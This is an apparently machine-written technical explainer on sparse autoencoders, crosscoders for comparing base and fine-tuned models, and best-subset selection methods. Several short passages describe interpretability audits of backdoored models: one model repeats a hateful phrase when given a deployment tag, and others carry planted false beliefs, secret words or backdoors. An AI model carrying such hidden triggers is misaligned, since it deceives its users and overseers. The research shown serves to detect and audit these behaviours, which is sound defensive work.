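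*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a loss of up to about 25% on the same model, with about 22 of 4,096 latents active. It attributes the loss to strong correlations between the directions, which make a large $\lambda$ necessary to keep out latents that merely resemble the active ones. A large $\lambda$ shrinks every activation. This is consistent with the formula above, where overlap increases shrinkage only if it forces $\lambda$ up. The paper measures shrinkage by comparing the 1-norm of the reconstructed vector with that of the original, so the 25% may also include loss from features that the autoencoder missed entirely.

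In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) separated shrinkage from missing features. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 artificial features, each active in 5% of inputs, into 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of them and dropped the 10 with the lowest weight in its training loss. Bal then trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the network's activations. Some had a 1-norm penalty, and others instead used TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each input. For 5,000 new inputs, Bal kept each autoencoder's choice of active latents and refitted only the sizes of their activations.

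| Autoencoder | Active latents | Average change in activations | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 4.23 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK, $k = 4$ | 4.00 | −0.05% | 64.8% |

The 1-norm's activations were roughly 18% below their best values, while TopK's were neither too small nor too large on average. This is the clearest evidence that the penalty causes the shrinkage. The reduction in error is harder to interpret, because refitting also removed almost two thirds of TopK's error. TopK has no penalty, so the encoder must also have been inaccurate. Four activations can also closely fit a vector of only eight numbers, so refitting would probably remove a much smaller share of the error in a language model.

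Shrinkage also matters when someone uses a latent for monitoring, because it pushes some activations below a fixed alarm threshold that their true values would have exceeded.

### Latents that never fire

In the lasso, a feature with zero weight gets a nonzero weight again once it matches the residual well enough. A latent in a sparse autoencoder can instead stay at zero permanently, and researchers then call it dead. This happens because ReLU is flat below zero, so if a latent's value before ReLU is negative for every input, its encoder weights get no gradient and stop changing.

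The 1-norm can push latents into this state. Whenever latent $i$ is active, a gradient step changes its value before ReLU in proportion to $a_i^\top r - \lambda$, where $a_i$ is the latent's direction and $r$ is the residual. Early in training, many directions still match the data poorly. If $a_i^\top r$ stays below $\lambda$, the latent's value before ReLU keeps falling until the latent no longer fires on any input.

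*Feature Starvation* adds an argument about correlated directions. The encoder's task is to reproduce the lasso solution for each input. If two active directions have a cosine similarity of $\rho$, a small change in the input can change their activations by up to $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times as much. This factor is 3.2 for $\rho = 0.9$ and 10 for $\rho = 0.99$. A single-layer encoder needs very large weights to follow these changes, but gradient descent tends to keep weights moderate. According to the paper, training then pushes the values of the unstable latents below zero, where they remain.

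The steepness is a mathematical fact, but the last step is a conjecture about training. The paper proves that adding a squared penalty of strength $\lambda_2$ limits the factor to $1/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$. For Llama 3.1 8B, a larger language model, it uses $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$, which gives a limit of about 35. Two directions alone would exceed that limit only with a match above 0.999, although larger groups can exceed it with smaller matches. The proof therefore doesn't show that the squared penalty would rescue latents with moderate overlaps.

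The argument also doesn't single out the 1-norm. As an input gradually changes, the soft thresholding produced by a 1-norm penalty raises an activation smoothly from zero, whereas the hard thresholding produced by a 0-norm penalty makes it jump. If steep changes kill latents, the 0-norm should kill more of them. On artificial data with an expected coherence of 0.9, autoencoders with a plain 1-norm penalty switched between dense solutions with heavy shrinkage and nearly empty ones as the settings varied. This supports the claim that training is unstable, but the paper's tables of dead latents compare TopK with the paper's own method and leave out the plain 1-norm.

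The data also affect how many latents die. In the early autoencoders for Pythia 70M, the same $\lambda$ left 6 dead latents out of 2,048 in one layer and 422 in another. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) reports a cause that is present before training begins. In some networks, a few entries of the activation vector are large for every input. A latent whose initial encoder weights point away from this constant part gets a negative value on every input, so it starts out dead.

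Simon and colleagues measure the problem by $\gamma$, the length of the mean activation vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. With 100,000 inputs, the predicted share of latents that start out dead because of ReLU is

$$\Phi(-4.26/\gamma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is practically zero for $\gamma = 1$ and 39% for $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for the protein model AlphaFold3. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the observed share was 0.82. They mainly used TopK autoencoders, in which a latent can also die because it never ranks among the $k$ largest. Counting both causes, 98% of latents started out dead on AlphaFold3, and subtracting the mean activation reduced this to under 5%.

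Other autoencoders without a 1-norm penalty also have dead latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents per input over a batch. With an average of about 15, some latents fired so rarely that they counted as dead, even though training included an extra loss to revive them.

*Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) compares a 1-norm penalty directly with TopK and finds fewer dead units with TopK. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, 41.7% of units died with the 1-norm penalty and 34.4% with TopK. On Shapes3D, a set of simple three-dimensional scenes, 90.6% died with the 1-norm penalty, and 86 specialised units survived, compared with 328 for TopK. But the networks with the 1-norm penalty were also sparser, which could itself leave more units unused, and the plotted comparison covers a single random seed. The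 results are therefore weak evidence that the 1-norm penalty causes more units to die than TopK does at the same sparsity.

### Directions that match no true feature

In the toy network, where the true features are known, Bal counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. The table shows averages over three runs for the 22 features that the network represented.

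| Autoencoder | Active latents | Squared error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| 1-norm, $\lambda = 0.03$ | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| 1-norm, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, $k = 9$ | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK, $k = 6$ | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK, $k = 4$ | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

With about four active latents, TopK recovered all 22 features and the 1-norm recovered about 17. With more active latents, the two methods recovered similar shares of the features. At six, for example, interpolating between the 1-norm's results gives about 54%, practically the same as TopK. TopK's advantage in squared error was much more consistent, and shrinkage explains part of that advantage.

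The number of active latents affected recovery more than the choice of method did. An average input contains about one of the 22 features, so an autoencoder with nine active latents can use the extra ones to fit the input with directions that match no feature.

TopK's lead at four active latents may also depend on details of the training. Bal later retrained the TopK autoencoders with exactly repeatable runs. With $k = 13$, the new autoencoder recovered 18 of the 22 features (82%), while the earlier runs had recovered 11% on average. This difference is about three times as large as the gap between TopK and the 1-norm, so the comparison needs to be repeated before it can count as strong evidence against the 1-norm.

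A latent can also have the right direction without responding to its feature. In the repeatable run with $k = 4$, two of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature appeared alone. The network had stored two pairs of features, with the features in each pair in opposite directions, and the autoencoder had learned one latent per pair. Because of the ReLU, each of these latents could fire for only one feature in its pair, but a cosine that ignores the sign counts it as a match for both. Switching the latent off had no effect on the other feature, but forcing it on with the opposite sign changed that feature's output.

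With $k = 13$, three of the 18 recovered features had a latent that never fired for them. In the summary, Bal gives a much higher figure, 77%, for the earlier run, but that is 17 of all 22 best matches, and only one of those 17 had reached a cosine of 0.90. In the toy comparison, Bal ran these causal tests only on TopK autoencoders. The problem with opposite directions should also affect autoencoders with a 1-norm penalty, because they also use ReLU.

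The 1-norm can also favour a wrong dictionary over the true one. Suppose one feature appears only together with another, both have strength 1, and their directions are orthogonal. With the true directions, the activations add up to 2 when both features appear, whereas a single latent for the combination needs an activation of only 1.41. Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary under the 1-norm never contains a feature that is active only when another feature is active. But penalising the number of active latents would favour the same mistake, because the combined latent reduces that number from 2 to 1.

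## Can an L1 penalty make an old feature look new in a fine-tuned model?

Yes, an L1 penalty can make a concept look like a product of fine-tuning even though the base model, the model before fine-tuning, already had it. Fine-tuning is further training that, for example, turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in a chat model and found that about two thirds were also clearly present in the base model.

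### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary for two models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it to compare models or layers. For each token, the encoder reads the activation vectors of both models and computes one activation $f_j$ for each latent $j$. Each latent has two directions, one per model, and the decoder uses them to approximate the two vectors separately:

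$$x^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad x^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}},$$

apart from a constant offset for each model. Training minimises the squared error for both models plus the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2 + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2\right).$$

The sum of the two lengths is a 1-norm, so it has a corner where one of them is zero. If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model, the penalty can reduce its base direction to zero. Lindsey and colleagues also considered using the length of the two directions stacked into one vector, $\sqrt{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2^2 + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2^2}$, which has no corner where only the base direction is zero. They note that it gives a better trade-off between error and the number of active latents. But Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues write in *Insights on Crosscoder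 Model Diffing* that it does not produce latents that belong to only one model, which the comparison was meant to find.

To sort the latents, Minder and colleagues use the relative norm difference,

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2 - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2,\, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2)}\right).$$

$\Delta_j$ is 1 if the base direction is zero, 0.5 if both directions have the same length, and 0 if the chat direction is zero. A latent counts as chat-only if $\Delta_j$ is at least 0.9, shared if $\Delta_j$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if $\Delta_j$ is at most 0.1.

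Lindsey and colleagues had compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model in this way, using a crosscoder with a million latents. The relative lengths fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand latents specific to each model. The researchers interpreted the specific latents as features the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning, but they called the results very preliminary and noted that most of these latents were hard to interpret.

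### Complete shrinkage

Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models but a strength of 3 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model. With half the squared error as the loss and $\lambda = 1$, soft thresholding applies to each model separately. The latent contributes $3 - 1 = 2$ to the chat reconstruction and nothing to the base reconstruction, because 0.9 is below the cutoff of 1. Its base direction is therefore zero and $\Delta_j$ is 1. The latent counts as chat-only, even though the base model has the concept at 30% of the chat model's strength.

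Minder and colleagues call this error complete shrinkage. The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage in ordinary sparse autoencoders, where it makes activations too small. Here it makes the base model appear to lack a concept it has. The missing 0.9 remains in the base model's reconstruction error, where a later test can detect it.

### Latent decoupling

The other error can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. If one shared latent has an activation of 5 and two directions of length 1, its penalty is $5(1 + 1) = 10$ times $\lambda$. The crosscoder can instead use a base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with an activation of 5. The reconstructions stay the same, and the penalty is

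$$5(1 + 0) + 5(0 + 1) = 10$$

times $\lambda$, also the same. The 1-norm penalty therefore has no preference between the two solutions, although one latent is active in the first and two in the second. With the stacked length, the shared latent would cost $5\sqrt2 \approx 7.1$ and the separate latents 10, so the shared latent would win.

A limited dictionary can break the tie in favour of the wrong solution. Suppose a concept appears with strength 1 in both models on 60 tokens, only in the chat model on 25 and only in the base model on 15. An accurate description needs three latents, one for each case. But the activations can be reproduced with two, a chat-only latent active on all 85 tokens where the chat model has the concept and a base-only latent active on all 75 where the base model has it.

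| Solution | Places in the dictionary | Penalty, in units of $\lambda$ | Active latents, summed over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| shared, chat-only and base-only | 3 | 160 | 100 |
| chat-only and base-only | 2 | 160 | 160 |

The two-latent solution frees a latent in the dictionary at no extra penalty, and the crosscoder can use it to reduce error elsewhere. A limit on the number of active latents favours the three-latent solution instead. Minder and colleagues call the splitting of a shared concept "latent decoupling".

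Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared small models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with their base models and were puzzled to find almost as many latents specific to the base model as to the fine-tuned one, often for similar contexts. Decoupling may also explain this symmetry, which they reproduced in artificial data by giving both models the same concepts but letting the models use them on different tokens.

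### Latent Scaling

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It takes a latent's contribution to the chat model and finds the multiple $\beta$ of it that best fits a target $y$:

$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_t \left\|\beta\, f_j(t)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y(t)\right\|_2^2,$$

where $t$ runs over tokens. They compute $\beta$ once with a target from the base model and once with the matching target from the chat model, then divide the first value by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the base model's target hardly contains the concept, and a ratio near 1 means that it contains the concept as much as the chat model's does.

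The target for the error ratio is the part of the activations that the other latents leave unexplained. In the shrinkage example, $\beta$ is $0.9/2 = 0.45$ for the base model and $3/2 = 1.5$ for the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.3. The target for the reconstruction ratio is the crosscoder's reconstruction. In the decoupling example, the base reconstruction contains the concept on 60 of the 85 tokens where the chat-only latent is active, so the ratio is 0.71.

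Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Both examples fail this test. The thresholds are above zero because even a truly new concept can overlap with features in the base model. The exact cutoffs are a matter of judgement, so they also count latents at a range of thresholds.

### The test on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of 26 in the small open language model Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. One used the 1-norm penalty, and the other used BatchTopK, which directly limits the average number of active latents. On held-out text, the 1-norm crosscoder explained about 84% of the variance in the activations and the BatchTopK crosscoder about 88%.

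| Latents | 1-norm | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only, but false by Latent Scaling (ratio above 0.6) | 2,132 (67%) | 1 (0.7%) |

The stricter thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 reject more of the chat-only latents found with the 1-norm. Only 982 had both ratios below 0.6, so fewer than a third can pass, and only 13 had both below 0.2. With BatchTopK, 301 latents had both ratios below 0.2, which is more than the 134 classified as chat-only. A cutoff of 0.9 on the norm difference therefore misses some concepts that are specific to the chat model.

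Minder and colleagues found direct evidence of decoupling by comparing the directions of latents. Among the latents learned with the 1-norm, they found 109 pairs in which a chat-only direction and a base-only direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9. BatchTopK had no comparable pairs. In 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, so the models seem to represent the same concept but use it differently. The pairs involve at most 3% of the chat-only latents, so if decoupling is as common as the reconstruction ratios suggest, the base model's version of a concept must usually be spread over several latents.

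### Which latents change the model's behaviour

Latent Scaling could itself be misleading, so Minder and colleagues also tested which latents account for the chat model's behaviour. For 512 conversations, they took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then used KL divergence to measure how much the resulting next-token predictions differed from those of the unaltered chat model.

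With all latents included, both crosscoders reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens measured (tokens 2 to 10). The 1-norm crosscoder therefore captured the overall difference between the models as well as BatchTopK did, but it failed to identify which latents were responsible.

Minder and colleagues ranked the 1-norm's 3,176 chat-only latents by norm difference, along with the same number of top-ranked latents from BatchTopK. With BatchTopK, the top half of the ranking reduced the divergence over the first nine tokens by 50% and the bottom half by only 6%. With the 1-norm, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse. But when they ranked the 1-norm's latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half came close to BatchTopK's result. This is good evidence that some of the 1-norm's chat-only latents matter and that we can't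 tell which ones from the length of the base direction.

The false latents were also harder to interpret. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and the descriptions were scored on how well they predicted when the latent would fire. Among the 1-norm latents, those most affected by the two errors had the least predictive descriptions. BatchTopK's chat-only latents included ones for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own experiences. When Minder and colleagues artificially activated the latent for harmful requests, the chat model declined to give instructions for making cheese, then offered some general information about the process.

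### Other models

Minder and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. The table gives the number of latents with a norm difference of at least 0.9 and the share of them that Latent Scaling classed as false.

| Fine-tuned model | 1-norm: apparently new | False | BatchTopK: apparently new | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
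| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The 1-norm's error rate was highest for the medical and reasoning models, which started from models that had already been fine-tuned. Perhaps there was less real change, so artefacts made up most of what appeared new. BatchTopK's error rate can't be measured in these two comparisons because no latent reached the cutoff.

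Minder and colleagues also analysed a smaller 1-norm crosscoder that another group had trained on the same Gemma models. Many of its 265 chat-only latents had high error ratios, which suggests complete shrinkage, but others behaved like real differences between the models. So the problem isn't limited to one training run, though the same researchers did all of these analyses, on small models and mostly at a single middle layer.

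### Small changes that BatchTopK can miss

BatchTopK is also biased, but towards shared latents. In an example by Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 on each of two models has a total benefit of 1.2, so it takes priority over a chat-only latent that lowers the loss by 1.0 on one model. When they selected the active latents for each model separately, they found more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of chat-only latents that passed Latent Scaling did not increase.

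In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserve part of the dictionary for each model. A reserved latent has no direction in the other model, whatever the training data. On artificial data with known concepts, this crosscoder found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard BatchTopK crosscoder did, but it usually also mislabelled more latents as exclusive. They argue that an auditor should accept this trade-off because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

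The bias matters most when fine-tuning changes little. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue that nearly all the active latents are then shared ones, because a rare change contributes little to the reconstruction error. Their crosscoder adds a loss for the difference between the two models' activations and lets only non-shared latents reduce it. In ten models with known narrow changes, such as a false belief or a secret word, it found latents that controlled the new behaviour. Earlier crosscoders did not find latents with comparable effects.

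Another remedy keeps the 1-norm. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues noticed that latents specific to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated concepts. They set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents, forced each to have the same direction in both models, and reduced their penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual strength. They then examined a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase when given a deployment tag. About 90% of the model-specific latents related to this behaviour. The result is encouraging, but they knew what to look for and did not check whether the base model had the same concepts. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports that shared latents of this kind do not solve the problem for narrow fine-tuning. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) combines TopK, a small 1-norm penalty and forced sharing of 6% of latents.

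*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) provides weaker evidence. A sparse autoencoder trained on activation differences partly isolated a planted backdoor, but a 1-norm crosscoder almost entirely failed to do so. However, the crosscoder's penalty left out the lengths of the directions, so the test does not cover the standard penalty, which includes them.

### Old features used in new ways

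A correct chat-only label doesn't show that fine-tuning created the concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses on different inputs, because each latent has only one activation for both models. They also point out that the crosscoders failed to capture much of the chat model's behaviour. Over whole responses, adding the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder missed reduced the divergence slightly more than adding the part it reconstructed.

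In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied a training method in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. They trained BatchTopK crosscoders on three models: the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher. To measure how training changed the student's use of each latent, they fed one student version's activations into both student inputs, then did the same with the other version, keeping the teacher's input fixed, and compared the latent activations.

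In three experiments, every latent that fired at least ten times in one version of the student also appeared in the other. More than 98% of the frequently used latents changed their firing rate by less than 20%. In one experiment, though, a latent for the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind in a model's reasoning, fired 35% less often after training. Yu and colleagues conclude that the student learned to use existing features differently and gained no new ones.

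The crosscoders could detect features specific to one model, since they assigned 42 and 30 latents mainly to the two larger teachers. But the student's activations before and after training differed by only 7–12% of their length, and Kassem and colleagues' results suggest that BatchTopK can miss changes this small. So the evidence that training changed how the student uses existing features is stronger than the evidence that it added no new ones.

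## Which methods come closer to the count, and what do they cost?

For a linear explanation, mixed-integer optimisation can find the best-fitting set of features of a given size and prove that it is the best. Specialised solvers often do this for thousands of features in under a minute. Faster methods start from a 1-norm answer and try to improve it, but they can keep its mistakes. For neural networks, every practical method approximates some part of the problem.

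### Refitting and forward selection

In Zhao and Yu's three-feature example, the target is $2x_1 + 3x_2$ plus noise, and feature 3 is an irrelevant blend of the other two. The table shows how much of the target's variance, excluding noise, each set of features leaves unexplained with its best weights.

| Features | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| none | 13 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.89 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.8 |
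| 2 and 3 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 |

Refitting removes the shrinkage with one small calculation, but it keeps the lasso's features. At $\lambda = 1$, the lasso selects the wrong set, features 2 and 3. Refitting raises their weights to 1.4 and 2.4 and lowers the unexplained variance from 2 to 0.8.

Refitting can also make predictions worse. In *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015) saw this in simulations with 500 observations and 100 features. They suspect overfitting, because the lasso had selected many features and refitting removed the shrinkage that had kept the coefficients of the irrelevant ones small.

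Greedy forward selection picks the same wrong pair. It starts with feature 3, the best single feature, and then adds feature 2. A third step would add feature 1 and show that feature 3 is useless, but someone who wants only two features stops before that step.

### Reweighting the 1-norm

The adaptive lasso runs the lasso again with a different penalty on each feature. If $\hat w_i$ is the weight from the earlier run, the new penalty is

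$$\lambda \sum_i \frac{|w_i|}{|\hat w_i|}.$$

When the new weights are close to the earlier ones, each selected feature contributes about 1 to the sum, so the sum is close to the count. Weights that were large earlier also shrink less.

At $\lambda = 0.1$ the lasso gives the three features weights of 1.7, 2.7 and 0.3, so the second run penalizes them by $0.59\lambda$, $0.37\lambda$ and $3.33\lambda$ per unit of weight. Suppose the second run selects only features 1 and 2. Shrinkage then leaves $0.59\lambda$ of feature 1 and $0.37\lambda$ of feature 2 in the residual, and feature 3 matches this residual at $\tfrac23(0.59 + 0.37)\lambda = 0.64\lambda$. This is far below its cutoff of $3.33\lambda$, so the adaptive lasso drops feature 3. In the ordinary lasso, the match was $1.33\lambda$, above the cutoff of $\lambda$, so feature 3 entered.

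If the first run used $\lambda = 1$ instead, it gave weights of 0, 0.8 and 1.8. Feature 1 then has an infinite penalty, so its weight stays at 0 in every later run.

Adding a small constant to each $|\hat w_i|$ keeps the penalties finite. With a constant of 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.01$ in the later runs, feature 1 returns in the second run with a weight of 1.49, and feature 3 drops out in the third run. Each run takes about as much computation as a lasso, but the user has to choose the constant, the $\lambda$ for the first run and the $\lambda$ for the later runs.

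### SCAD and MCP

SCAD and MCP change the shape of the penalty so that it stops growing once a weight is large. Bertsimas and colleagues give the formula for MCP, the minimax concave penalty:

$$P(w) = \begin{cases} \lambda|w| - \dfrac{w^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } |w| < \gamma\lambda, \\[2mm] \tfrac12\gamma\lambda^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

MCP has the same corner at zero as the 1-norm, so it can remove features. Its slope then falls steadily and reaches zero at $|w| = \gamma\lambda$, where $\gamma$ is an extra setting, so weights larger than this do not shrink. MCP approaches the 1-norm as $\gamma$ grows and produces hard thresholding at $\gamma = 1$. SCAD, the smoothly clipped absolute deviation, has slope $\lambda$ until $|w| = \lambda$, after which the slope falls to zero.

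These penalties are not convex, so an algorithm can stop at a local minimum. In the three-feature example with $\lambda = 0.45$ and $\gamma = 3$, the penalty is flat for weights above 1.35. The desired solution, with weights of 2 and 3 on features 1 and 2, is a local minimum, but so are weights of 1.4 and 2.4 on features 2 and 3. Both of these latter weights exceed 1.35, so the penalty doesn't shrink them, and feature 1 matches the residual at only 0.4, below the 0.45 required to enter. An algorithm that starts from the refitted lasso stays there. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that none of the existing algorithms for such penalties could show how far the result was from the global minimum.

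### Local search

Local search changes the set of features directly. Herlands and colleagues' method, Lass-0, refits the lasso's features, then tries adding each absent feature and removing each present one, refitting each time. It makes the change that most lowers the error plus $\lambda$ per feature, and repeats until no change helps. They prove that it reaches the exact minimum when the features are orthogonal. It chose fewer features than the lasso on seven of their nine real data sets (about 7 instead of 24 in one case) and slightly more on the other two.

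Lass-0 adds or removes features but doesn't swap them, and this matters in the three-feature example. Take the unexplained variance as the error and start from features 2 and 3:

- If $\lambda$ is below 0.8, adding feature 1 is worthwhile. Feature 3's weight then falls to about zero, Lass-0 removes it, and the answer is right.
- If $\lambda$ is between 0.8 and 1.09, no single addition or removal helps, and Lass-0 keeps features 2 and 3.
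- If $\lambda$ is between 1.09 and 1.89, Lass-0 removes feature 2 and ends with feature 3 alone.

Features 1 and 2 are the best answer for every $\lambda$ below 1.89. Replacing feature 3 with feature 1 lowers the error by 0.8 without changing the count, so a search that also tries swaps finds features 1 and 2 in all three cases.

*Fast Best Subset Selection* (Hazimeh and Mazumder, 2018) combines such a search with coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time with the others fixed. Coordinate descent takes much less computation than refitting all the weights, but it misses more improvements. With the weights of features 2 and 3 fixed at 1.4 and 2.4, adding feature 1 lowers the unexplained variance by only 0.16 instead of 0.8, so coordinate descent alone leaves it out for any $\lambda$ above 0.16.

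*L0Learn* (2022) reports that its software takes about as long as a fast 1-norm solver. *ParaDeAl* (2026) notes that the software's default is coordinate descent without swaps, so users have to switch the swaps on. Users also can't request exactly $k$ features and can only set $\lambda$, and the software considers at most 1,000 candidate features at a time.

### Exact search with a proof

Mixed-integer optimisation uses the same on-off switches $z_i$ as the exact counterfactual search, with $|w_i| \le Mz_i$ and at most $k$ switches on. A solver works by branch and bound:

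1. Relax the switches to values between 0 and 1, which gives a lower bound on the error of every valid set.
2. Find a valid set by some fast method. Its error is an upper bound on the best possible error.
3. Choose a feature and split the problem in two, one part with the feature included and one with it excluded. Compute a lower bound for each part.
4. Discard any part whose lower bound is no better than the best set found so far. Split the remaining parts until none are left.

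Bertsimas and colleagues show that letting the switches take any value between 0 and 1 leaves two limits on the weights, $|w_i| \le M$ and $\|w\|_1 \le kM$. An exact search can therefore use the 1-norm to compute its lower bounds.

In the three-feature example with a budget of one feature and $M = 10/3$, the best valid answer is feature 3, which leaves an error of 1.89. The relaxed problem spreads its weight over all three features and reaches an error of 0.93, so the solver has to split, starting with feature 3. Including feature 3 uses up the budget and gives an error of 1.89. Excluding it gives a relaxed error of 1.39, which is below 1.89, so the solver splits again on feature 2. Feature 2 alone leaves an error of 4 and feature 1 alone leaves 9, so the solver discards both, which proves that feature 3 is the best single feature. With a budget of two and $M = 3$, the solver doesn't need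 to split, because the relaxed problem returns weights of 2, 3 and 0, which already form a valid answer.

The optimality gap is the difference between the upper and lower bounds, divided by the upper bound. If a user stops the solver early with a gap of 5%, the lowest possible error is at most 5% below the error of the set it has found. No other method so far gives such a guarantee for correlated features. The guarantee applies only to the error in this sample, so it doesn't prove that the selected features are the ones the model uses.

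### Problem sizes and solving times

Before 2015, standard software for best subset selection could handle about 30 features. Bertsimas and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial solver, to find the best set and prove it optimal within minutes for problems with hundreds of features and thousands of observations. With thousands of features and at most 100 observations, they found near-optimal sets in minutes, but proving optimality took hours. On a diabetes data set with 64 features, the solver found the best set early and spent most of the run proving it was optimal.

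In *Sparse Regression at Scale*, Hazimeh, Mazumder and Saab (2020) present a specialised solver, L0BnB, which adds a ridge penalty on the squared weights to make the lower bounds tighter. They tested it on artificial data with 1,000 observations, 10 relevant features and a correlation of 0.1 between features, and stopped it at a gap of 1%. The middle column uses the ridge penalty that brings the weights closest to their true values.

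| Features | A tenth of the best ridge penalty | Best ridge penalty | Ten times the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 s | 0.7 s | 0.01 s |
| 10,000 | 12 s | 3 s | 0.06 s |
| 100,000 | 545 s | 34 s | 0.5 s |
| 1,000,000 | gap of 23% after 4 hours | 1,112 s | 8 s |

The limit $M$ also has a large effect on solving time. With a million features and the best ridge penalty, the solver took 2 minutes with the tightest valid limit and 3 hours with no limit. Hazimeh and colleagues used the true features to choose both settings, which a real user can't do. If $M$ is too small, it rules out the right answer. The ridge penalty also brings back some shrinkage, so the final weights need a refit.

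Two groups moved the search to graphics processors in 2026. *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models* (Lucas, Meng and Mazumder, 2026) reports a sixfold speedup over L0BnB with 100,000 features and 10,000 observations, a size at which commercial solvers ran out of memory.

Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, tested their solver on harder data, with a correlation of 0.9 between features and as many observations as features. With a limit of ten features, it proved optimality for 16,000 candidates in 31 seconds. Gurobi needed 2.7 hours for 4,000 candidates, and for 8,000 its optimality gap was still 100% after three hours. Classification is harder, and a logistic regression with 500 candidates took their solver 72 minutes. One with 16,000 candidates took under two minutes, probably because it also had 16,000 observations. On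 a real data set with about 90,000 features and 2,300 observations, finding the best 5 features took 34 seconds and finding the best 45 took 37 minutes.

By these figures, an exact search can easily handle the explanation of a single prediction by a linear model with a few dozen or a few hundred features. The solvers cover linear and logistic regression and similar models, but not a mask that acts directly on a deep network.

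### Networks

When a network computes the error or chooses the features, training needs gradients, and the count provides none. The table lists what each design minimises and where it approximates.

| Design | Training minimises the error plus | What is approximate | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gates | $\lambda$ × expected number of open gates | gates can be partly open | $\lambda$, noise level, cutoff |
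| Gated SAE | $\lambda$ × 1-norm of the gate values | the count | $\lambda$ |
| JumpReLU | $\lambda$ × number of active latents | the gradient | $\lambda$, window width |
| TopK | nothing, with $k$ latents per input | the choice of latents | $k$, auxiliary loss |
| BatchTopK | nothing, with $k$ latents on average | the choice of latents | $k$, auxiliary loss |
| p-annealing | $\lambda$ × sum of activations to the power $p$ | the count | $\lambda$, schedule for $p$ |

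### Learned gates

A gate multiplies an input feature by 0 or 1. Suppose each gate opens at random, independently of the others, with a trainable probability $\pi_i$. The expected number of open gates is the sum of these probabilities, which is smooth. The expected error changes linearly with each probability when the others stay fixed, so at least one of the best solutions has only probabilities of 0 and 1 and also solves the original problem of penalizing the exact count.

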